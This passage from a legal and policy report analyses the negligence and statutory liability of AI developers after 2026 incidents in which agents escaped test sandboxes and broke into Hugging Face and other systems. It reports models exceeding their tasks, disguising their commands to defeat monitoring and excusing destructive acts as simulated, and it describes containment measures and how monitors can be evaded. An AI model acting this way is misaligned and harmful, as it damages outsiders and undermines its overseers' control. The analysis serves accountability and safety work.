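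Outside tests gave no warning either. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but was measuring what the model could do rather than whether it would cause harm. The UK government had said, when announcing AISI's first report on AI trends, that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

Given this history, Anthropic has a respectable argument that the first incidents were not foreseeable, since it and others had looked for misconduct. A claimant would answer that impossible tasks and confusing signals are common in hacking tests, so an assessment that omits them is a weak precaution. The claimant could add that the burden of including them was modest, because Anthropic had made the new scenarios a standard part of its testing by September. Anthropic's own files also contained some evidence that in about 0.025% of Mythos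 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the ground that its surroundings were simulated. A jury could fairly be asked whether a reasonable developer would have noticed such a rare pattern and seen what it could lead to.

Neither side has much independent evidence yet. Anthropic and OpenAI designed, ran and graded nearly all of these experiments on their own models. Results that embarrass the company, such as the 82% figure, are therefore more persuasive than results showing that its commercial products are safe. Some outside checks have been light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Outsiders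 can check the Mythos 5 transcript more thoroughly because Anthropic has published it, along with a simpler version of its auditing program. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of the four incidents.

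## Industry practice: the defences developers use

A developer accused of carelessness will probably answer that it did what other developers do. Courts call a trade's usual practice "custom". Following custom helps the defendant, because a precaution that a whole trade leaves out may be expensive or useless, but a court can still find the developer careless.

### Tugboats without radios

The leading American decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Learned Hand wrote fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard a radio forecast and taken shelter, but the two towing the barges had no working radio. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

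Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by comparing the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He also doubted that there was any custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He was willing to say that the owners who had thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

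This last point applies to AI developers, who adopt different defences at different times. If one developer blocks escape attempts as they happen and another reads the transcripts a week later, a claimant suing the second can use the first to show that blocking was practical. But Hand did not hold that every precaution becomes compulsory as soon as one firm adopts it. He was writing about a cheap radio, and a claimant would need more argument to show that reasonable care required an expensive defence.

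Because so few companies test the most capable models, a court could also look at practice in related industries. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malware samples and unfinished apps cannot do damage elsewhere.

### Before and after July 2026

A court compares a defendant's conduct with what others were doing at the time, so the dates matter. Most public detail about what AI developers do comes from three company documents: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the November document at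 length.

| Defence | Before the July 2026 disclosures | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Usual for hacking tests, but with gaps | OpenAI trains its frontier models offline. Anthropic asks evaluators to keep hacking tests offline by default |
| Independent barriers | Anthropic relied largely on one layer. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service | OpenAI surrounds each job with three barriers. Anthropic moved risky tests to stronger sandboxes |
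| Limits in instructions | Anthropic told models they were offline, without saying where they could look | Anthropic requires a list of targets, permitted actions and network limits |
| Live monitoring | OpenAI watched many training runs but not every test. Anthropic mostly sampled test transcripts afterwards | OpenAI monitors all research use of frontier models. Anthropic blocks escape attempts before they run |
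| Authority to stop a run | OpenAI's on-call staff could let a suspicious run continue | OpenAI expects staff to pause unless they can clear the alert |
| Testing the containment | Anthropic's models probed its own sandboxes | OpenAI's strongest models attack its barriers continually |
| Conditions for outside evaluators | Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about the connection | Anthropic has written conditions |
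| Pauses | Published policies promised them, and Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April | Both companies paused some training and testing |

Few of these defences were new ideas in July. Both companies already had monitors, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies. But the companies had not applied much of this to hacking tests. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered the greater risk. Anthropic ran a company-wide security drive from April, but admits that it missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

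A developer could argue that an oversight was reasonable because two well-staffed companies both made it. *The T.J. Hooper* makes that defence risky. The tug owners in that case had never bought radios, whereas these companies had the equipment and did not use it on some of their most dangerous runs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues that the incidents show a need for stronger standards across the industry. That argument concerns what the industry should do next, but a claimant would quote it as a sign that the whole industry had lagged.

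Anthropic's conditions for evaluators are the most useful part of this record for a court because they are specific. Evaluators must confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and that each exercise has a solution. They should phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and avoid telling the model anything about its surroundings that may turn out to be false. The model being tested should also first try to break out under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. This partly solves the problem of finding a mock attacker as good as the newest model, provided the model uses its full abilities.

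OpenAI's three barriers are a restricted sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. OpenAI designed its controls so that one compromised job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which matters because layers that share a flaw can fail together.

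### How quickly a run stops

In August OpenAI set itself two time limits. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

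The new default probably matters more than the number of minutes. Had the August rule applied on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff would have needed a good reason to let the suspicious run continue, rather than a good reason to stop it. The wording still leaves some discretion, since staff who are "expected to pause" might not do so.

On 20 September, soon after the rule was introduced, an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours. Anyone harmed in those two hours would have had a good argument that OpenAI took several times longer than it had itself decided a careful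 response should take.

At the beginning of September, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was still building an automated shutdown (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's current central system, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. If the system itself fails, the models' output also stops.

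The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the run. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding, a faster switch would have saved very little time. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by stopping a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A court estimating how much damage a faster response would have prevented should measure the response time from the model's first forbidden action.

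### What the defences cost

Hand's formula requires a figure for the burden of each precaution. OpenAI has published one for monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.

Suppose a series of tests uses $1 million of inference compute and monitoring it would cost about $200,000. If an escape would do $10 million of damage to outsiders, monitoring is worth the money when it lowers the chance of that damage by more than two percentage points. Monitoring a translation test would probably not meet that threshold, but monitoring a hacking test with the usual safeguards off easily could, at least since the summer's incidents.

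The 20% figure is an estimate, and OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between workloads. The company has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. A spokesperson said customers would not be charged for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That suggests OpenAI can afford it, though Hand's formula does not depend on the defendant's wealth.

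Some of the burden is not financial. The same article quotes earlier OpenAI research that found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent. Anthropic therefore changed its live monitor before using it in training, to avoid rewarding models for evading it. A developer that left a monitor out of training for this reason would have a respectable defence, but the defence would be much weaker if it left the monitor out of a test that the model does not learn from.

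The cost of pauses is harder to estimate. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" without giving a sum. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, though it had stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

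A developer would count the customers it lost to a rival during a pause as part of its burden. A court measuring the burden on society should discount this loss heavily, because the rival gained most of what the developer lost. The court should still count staff time and delays to useful products and research.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and most teams had finished by early summer. If each engineer spent three months on it, they did about 37 years of work in total. Only part of that work concerned containment, and the engineers did not find the open connection in the contractor's tests. A large security budget is therefore poor evidence that a developer took any particular precaution.

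### Whether hacking tests should ever be online

Companies disagree about whether models should have internet access during training and testing. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported OpenAI's decision in October, and the company now describes offline training as the responsible way to develop frontier models. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, the contractor in several of the summer's incidents, argues that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Some security experts agree that cutting models off from the internet may hide what they can do.

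Lahav's argument has some force, even though Irregular has an obvious interest in the question. Real attackers look things up, download tools and face defences that weren't designed for an exercise. If a test is too artificial, a developer may underestimate its model and release it with weak safeguards, and that could do much more harm than any test would.

The main argument against a connection is that it puts third parties at risk without their consent. The developer and the public benefit from a realistic test, but a stranger's server may be harmed, and some victims may never find out. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne told Claims Journal, "We don't really know the scale of the problem."

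Testers can get some of the realism without the risk by building a copy of part of the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training in an offline world of this kind. However, some of Anthropic's models had convinced themselves that the real internet was simulated, and training in convincing copies may make a model more likely to believe this. If so, developers that rely on copies have even more reason to make sure a real connection never opens by accident.

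Anthropic takes a middle position. Its partners' hacking tests are offline by default, but it will consider an exception for an unreleased model if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. This seems close to what reasonable care requires, but the tester should also be able to name a decision that an offline test could not inform well enough, such as how strong the safeguards at release must be. Because isolation has been customary for so long, a developer that connects a test to the internet should have to explain why, and "more realistic" is too vague a reason when people outside the test bear the risk.

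### Repairs made after the harm

The rules of evidence mostly prevent a claimant from showing the jury everything that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in August and asking why they had not fixed it in June. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a party from proving negligence with later precautions that would have made an earlier harm less likely. Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code does much the same in that state's courts.

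One reason for the rule is that a repair is not an admission of fault, since a careful company also learns from accidents. Baron Bramwell, a Victorian English judge, objected to reasoning that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The other reason is that companies might delay repairs if a jury could treat them as evidence of fault.

The protection has limits, and several of them matter for containment:

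- **Feasibility.** If a developer claims that nobody could have stopped a run within an hour, the claimant can answer with Control Room. A developer that admits the precaution was possible keeps the evidence out.
- **Control.** If Anthropic denied having any say over how a contractor set up its tests, the claimant could use the conditions it now imposes on contractors to show that it had the power to impose them.
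- **Contradicting a witness.** An engineer who testified that the old sandbox was as safe as anyone could make it might open the door to evidence of the new one. Judges apply this exception narrowly, because otherwise almost any defence would trigger it.
- **Repairs by others.** Federal appeals courts have generally held that the rule protects only the party that made the repair. OpenAI's new monitoring could therefore be evidence against Google, although a precaution adopted in August says little about what was customary in May.

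The federal rule also covers claims that a product was defective, but in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability claims of that kind.

The most important limit is that both rules cover only what a defendant does after the harm or event in the lawsuit, so a fix made after a near miss but before the harm is admissible. OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service on 6 and 7 July, and its models began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face could therefore present the rebuild to a jury as evidence that OpenAI knew the service was vulnerable and chose to repair the software without watching the agents more closely. OpenAI could cite the rebuild to show that it had responded.

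Similarly, OpenAI's August precautions are later repairs in a lawsuit about July, but somebody injured by an escape in November could use them to show what OpenAI already knew how to do. This should not discourage many repairs, because a developer that fixes a problem after a near miss is less likely to face a lawsuit over harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the attack, describes how staff paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in new ways, then added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Some of this work presumably came before 11 July. If so, the rule would not exclude that part, which would show that OpenAI could already pause a model and monitor its complete runs.

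The rule also has less effect on what companies write about their mistakes. Many federal courts exclude evidence of a repair but admit an investigation into what went wrong. Anthropic's statement that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" describes its past practice, so a judge might well admit it but exclude the list of fixes that follows. Companies' lawyers will notice this, and future reports may be less candid.

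### Companies' own promises

Leading developers publish frameworks stating what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A claimant can offer a framework as evidence of what the developer thought necessary. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a police car crash, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are evidence of what due care requires, though they do not fix the legal standard. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was common.

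A commitment in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bears directly on the events of July. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The policy commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its red lines* (Nolan, 2026).

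Several critics told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet this definition, because the models had worked for days without human direction and combined several unknown flaws. But the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones these models had used. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

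The dispute may matter less to Hugging Face than it seems, because the main evidence that the models were Critical is the attack itself, which OpenAI could not have relied on beforehand. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI should have recognised the danger from what its models did in May and June, or from tests it should have run. Anyone harmed later would have a much stronger argument. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a newer model, Astra, might be Critical. Without waiting to be certain, it applied its strictest safeguards to Astra and kept many of the model's workloads paused until they met the new requirements. This is a sensible way to interpret a threshold of this kind.

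The framework's lower "High" level may give Hugging Face a better argument. OpenAI had already classed GPT-5.6 as High for hacking, and that level calls for protections against the model's own misbehaviour when staff use it heavily in-house. In February critics had accused OpenAI of omitting these protections for an earlier model. OpenAI replied that they applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the earlier model had not shown it could. The July agents clearly could, but OpenAI might still answer that running a test is not the kind of in-house use the framework covers.

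A developer's best general defence is that it promised more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's separate Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond legal requirements. A court should take this defence seriously, because a company that promises to pause within 30 minutes and takes 40 has broken its own rule but has not necessarily been careless.

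### Whether liability discourages promises

If claimants can use a developer's broken promises against it in court, a cautious lawyer may advise the developer to promise nothing. Virginia's courts have long refused to admit a company's private safety rules as evidence, partly because a company that wrote strict rules could otherwise be worse off than one that wrote none.

This worry seems overstated for AI developers. Staying silent does not lower the standard of care, since a court can still consider what other companies do and what a precaution costs. It also deprives the developer of useful evidence, because a company that wrote a sensible rule can show the jury the rule and proof that it was followed. Kierans and colleagues cite research involving judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of this kind can reduce a company's liability exposure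 and help it get insurance. Developers also make promises to reassure customers, staff and governments, and some laws now require them to publish a framework.

OpenAI has made more promises since July. It published its 30-minute rule within a month of the dispute about its framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety before continuing a frontier training run. But no court has yet held a broken promise against an AI developer, so this is only weak evidence of what companies would do after losing a case.

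Developers are more likely to make their promises vague than to stop publishing them. A company can keep its framework but fill it with phrases like "all severity levels", which nobody can prove it has breached. A court can make this vagueness less useful to the company by asking how staff applied the phrase in practice. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject its advice. If the leaders rejected a recommendation shortly before an escape, a court would learn far more from that decision than from the published wording.

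## Statutes, regulators and the first lawsuits

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so some once-voluntary promises are now legal duties. New York and the European Union have passed similar laws. An injured firm would want to rely on such a law because, if it could show that the developer broke it, the firm might not have to argue about the burden of precautions and the probability of harm.

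### When breaking a law proves negligence

Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute without a good excuse counts as a failure to take reasonable care, because the legislature has already decided what a careful person does. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that was travelling at night without the lights New York law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that leaving off the lights was negligence in itself and that jurors had no power to excuse it.

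Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and this caused death or injury to a person or property. The injury must be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim must be someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

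Many claims fail because the statute was not meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost the case because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals.

Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that the defendant should have done more. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless. Similarly, a developer that files every report on time could still be careless if it runs its models in a sandbox that nobody has checked.

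### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight mechanisms.

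That is close to a rule about containment, but SB 53 leaves the choice of precautions to the developer and does not require a particular kind of sandbox, a monitor or a time limit for stopping a run. A court could therefore use the statute to hold a developer to its own framework, but not to decide whether the framework was good enough.

The definition of catastrophic risk creates a further difficulty. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

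Suppose a developer's framework promises live monitoring of every hacking test. The developer leaves one test unmonitored, and the model does $10 million of damage to a stranger's computers. The developer has probably broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. But the developer would argue that the stranger's loss, like the drowned sheep, is not the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, because the legislature was trying to prevent catastrophes. The stranger could reply that an attack by an uncontrolled model is exactly what the statute describes, and that only the size of the loss is different.

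The developer probably has the stronger argument, because the legislature chose such high thresholds. But the jury could still hear about the broken promise, just as it could hear about any other company safety rule.

A developer can also limit what the statute makes binding by promising less in its required framework. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its Frontier Governance Framework. If only the Frontier Governance Framework is the one SB 53 requires, OpenAI could violate its Preparedness Framework without violating the statute. Only the state's attorney general can seek the statute's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

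### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, because nobody was killed or injured and the harm was not catastrophic.

The statutory definition has four parts. One covers access to a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury, and another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Neither fits what OpenAI's models did, which was to break into a company and steal its passwords. A third part, on loss of control of a model, comes closer, but it applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, and no one was physically hurt.

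The remaining part is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading may be too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to test whether models could exploit software flaws, not to elicit deception of OpenAI.

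A regulator could therefore point to the transcripts in which agents disguised what their commands did. OpenAI could reply that the tests were small and did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That reply is probably good enough, but the question is closer than the one about injuries.

The narrow definition was a political choice. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and to be able to shut a model down. Its reporting rule would have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to qualify under that rule. According to KQED, Newsom signed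 SB 53 a year later only after its supporters softened it in response to industry pressure.

As a result, California has no routine way to learn about near misses, which are the best early evidence of how often containment fails. The Department of Agriculture had the same problem when zoos did not have to report escaped animals. A report under SB 53 would have gone to the state, not the public, but a regulator that had collected such reports could have warned other developers.

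### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reports. A break-in that hurts nobody physically would probably raise the same difficulty under the RAISE Act.

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. It names loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, and describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

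| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

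The code would have been more useful than SB 53 in July, because it lists cyberattacks among the serious incidents that developers should report, even if nobody is physically injured. OpenAI could say that it disclosed the incident publicly within about a day of linking its models to the attack, well within the five-day deadline. But because the deadline starts at discovery, a developer that is slow to discover break-ins by its own models can still easily meet it. A court should therefore ask separately whether the developer should have noticed sooner.

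### Does European law cover research?

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

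Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model, so the exclusion seems to apply to most of them. A separate exclusion covers models built solely for scientific research, but it is less likely to help a company that develops models for sale.

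The Commission could answer that the other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. It could also answer that Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to have been written for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never meant its models to leave. The phrase better fits the British test that AISI deliberately connected to the internet, but AISI is not an EU developer.

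More broadly, the Act clearly imposes some duties on developers before release. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for the strictest rules, which they may learn during training. The code of practice also calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. It would be odd if the law required a developer to assess loss of control during training but did not apply when control was lost.

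But the wording of the exclusion is plain, and judges may be unwilling to interpret it narrowly just because the result is inconvenient. Even if the lawyers are right, the exclusion removes only the duties under the AI Act. Article 2(8) requires excluded research to follow other EU law, and a national court could still hold the developer liable for careless testing.

### A liability clause in Congress

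The United States has no federal statute of this kind. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. None of them would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

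Taken literally, that clause comes close to strict liability. An escape from a test is by definition unintended, so the injured firm would have to prove what the model did and the losses that resulted, but not that anyone was careless. The clause could also cover a $10 million break-in, unlike the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which applies only to catastrophes. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and its sponsors may change it considerably before then.

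Some politicians have worried about a move in the opposite direction, towards shielding AI companies from liability. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers he opposed a liability exemption that he said AI companies were asking for.

### The claim Hugging Face has not brought

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant for an ordinary negligence suit. It had to rebuild machines and hire investigators, and it has its own records showing what happened. But it had not sued by the autumn, and a non-profit and the state of California brought the two suits over the attack.

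Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, the non-profit's founder, blamed unspecified "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, and the two companies worked together on the investigation. A company in that position may prefer a private settlement or a good relationship to years in court. The smaller businesses that Anthropic's models broke into might have less to lose by suing, but two of them had not noticed the attacks.

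The economic loss rule would also limit an ordinary negligence claim. Under this rule, courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The California Supreme Court applied the rule to a gas leak in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A storage well near Los Angeles had leaked natural gas for about four months, and thousands of residents left the area. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The court ruled against them because the leak had not damaged their property.

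The court worried that allowing such claims would leave no clear limit on who could recover. If a shop two miles from the leak could recover its lost sales, so might its suppliers, and then the suppliers' suppliers. The same concern applies to an AI system that shuts down a widely used website for a week. Thousands of companies might lose money, and a developer that had to compensate all of them could owe far more than its carelessness seemed to deserve.

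Hugging Face has a stronger claim than the shops near the well because it could argue that the harm to its servers was property damage, although some courts doubt that altered data counts. A company that lost business only because it could not reach Hugging Face would be in a position much closer to that of the shops.

California also makes exceptions when the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the tenant of an airport restaurant claimed that a contractor had taken too long to renovate it. The California Supreme Court let the tenant sue for lost profits even though the two had no contract. The work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant, and the loss was easy to foresee. A developer's test has no such connection with any outsider. Once the models have chosen a target, the developer can foresee who will be harmed, but only if someone is monitoring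 them.

The rule weakens the financial incentive to contain models. If an escape causes $10 million of loss, and $8 million of that is business lost by companies whose property was not damaged, the developer may face claims for only $2 million. A developer concerned only with its own liability would then reject a $3 million precaution that was certain to prevent the whole loss. The rule does not change the standard of care, because Hand's formula counts the whole injury, including losses that no one can recover.

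### A non-profit sues under a hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

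LASST relies on section 502 of the California Penal Code, which forbids anyone to access a computer, or cause someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The computer's owner can sue for compensation, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. Hugging Face has three years to sue under section 502, and doing so might avoid the economic loss rule. LASST doesn't own the computers, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break another law, as well as unfair or misleading ones.

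A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff put aside other projects to spend dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

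The court added that time spent preparing for the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI could argue that LASST's work explaining AI incidents is much the same as its work suing over them. The three briefings that LASST says it gave help distinguish the two, but LASST's claim that it suffered a loss itself is still one of the easier parts of the suit to attack.

Proving knowledge will be harder. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). In federal law, willful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, so carelessly failing to find out is not enough.

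The best evidence for LASST is that staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, let a suspicious run continue on 27 June, and restarted the tests on 7 July. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what the agents had been doing. If that is true, it shows poor communication, which could be negligent without being willful. To prove willfulness, LASST would need more evidence, such as proof that a manager chose not to read the logs because of what they might contain.

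LASST also alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and many of them did write that the attack was outside their task. The complaint cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars defendants from blaming the AI, but LASST still has to prove every element of its claim. Section 1714.46 does not settle whether a model's written reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge, so a court would have to decide.

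The unfair-practices claim depends more directly on care. Lotz reports that LASST calls it unfair for OpenAI to leave outsiders to bear the harm of its unsafe decisions. LASST also criticises OpenAI for switching off safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. California courts disagree about how to judge unfairness, but one common test, which is close to Hand's formula, weighs a practice's usefulness against the harm it does. OpenAI would point to the value of realistic testing, and LASST would reply that monitoring the tests would have kept most of that value and removed much of the danger.

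LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI, among other things, from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. This would add little to containment, because section 502 already forbids that conduct and an accidental escape would not obviously violate an order about knowing access. LASST also asks for a general ban on unfair practices, which could fail, as the Federal Trade Commission's order in *LabMD* did, because OpenAI could not tell from it what to do. A narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to keep hacking tests offline unless someone is monitoring them, would be easier to obey and enforce.

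An injunction also requires some danger that the harm will happen again. LASST points to other incidents, including intrusions into Australian government websites and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI can respond by citing everything it has changed since August, because the rule on evidence of later repairs does not stop a defendant from citing its own repairs to show that an order is unnecessary. OpenAI has publicly called the Hugging Face incident serious but says the suit is "completely without merit".

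### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The state had already subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and other states were also demanding information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

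California does not have to show that it lost anything. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public is harmed because it should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This theory avoids the economic loss rule and does not require Hugging Face, which is reluctant to sue, to bring a case.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out and were misusing outsiders' resources. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI's own technical report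 supports much of the second, though it attributes the failure to missed signals rather than a culture that values growth over safety.

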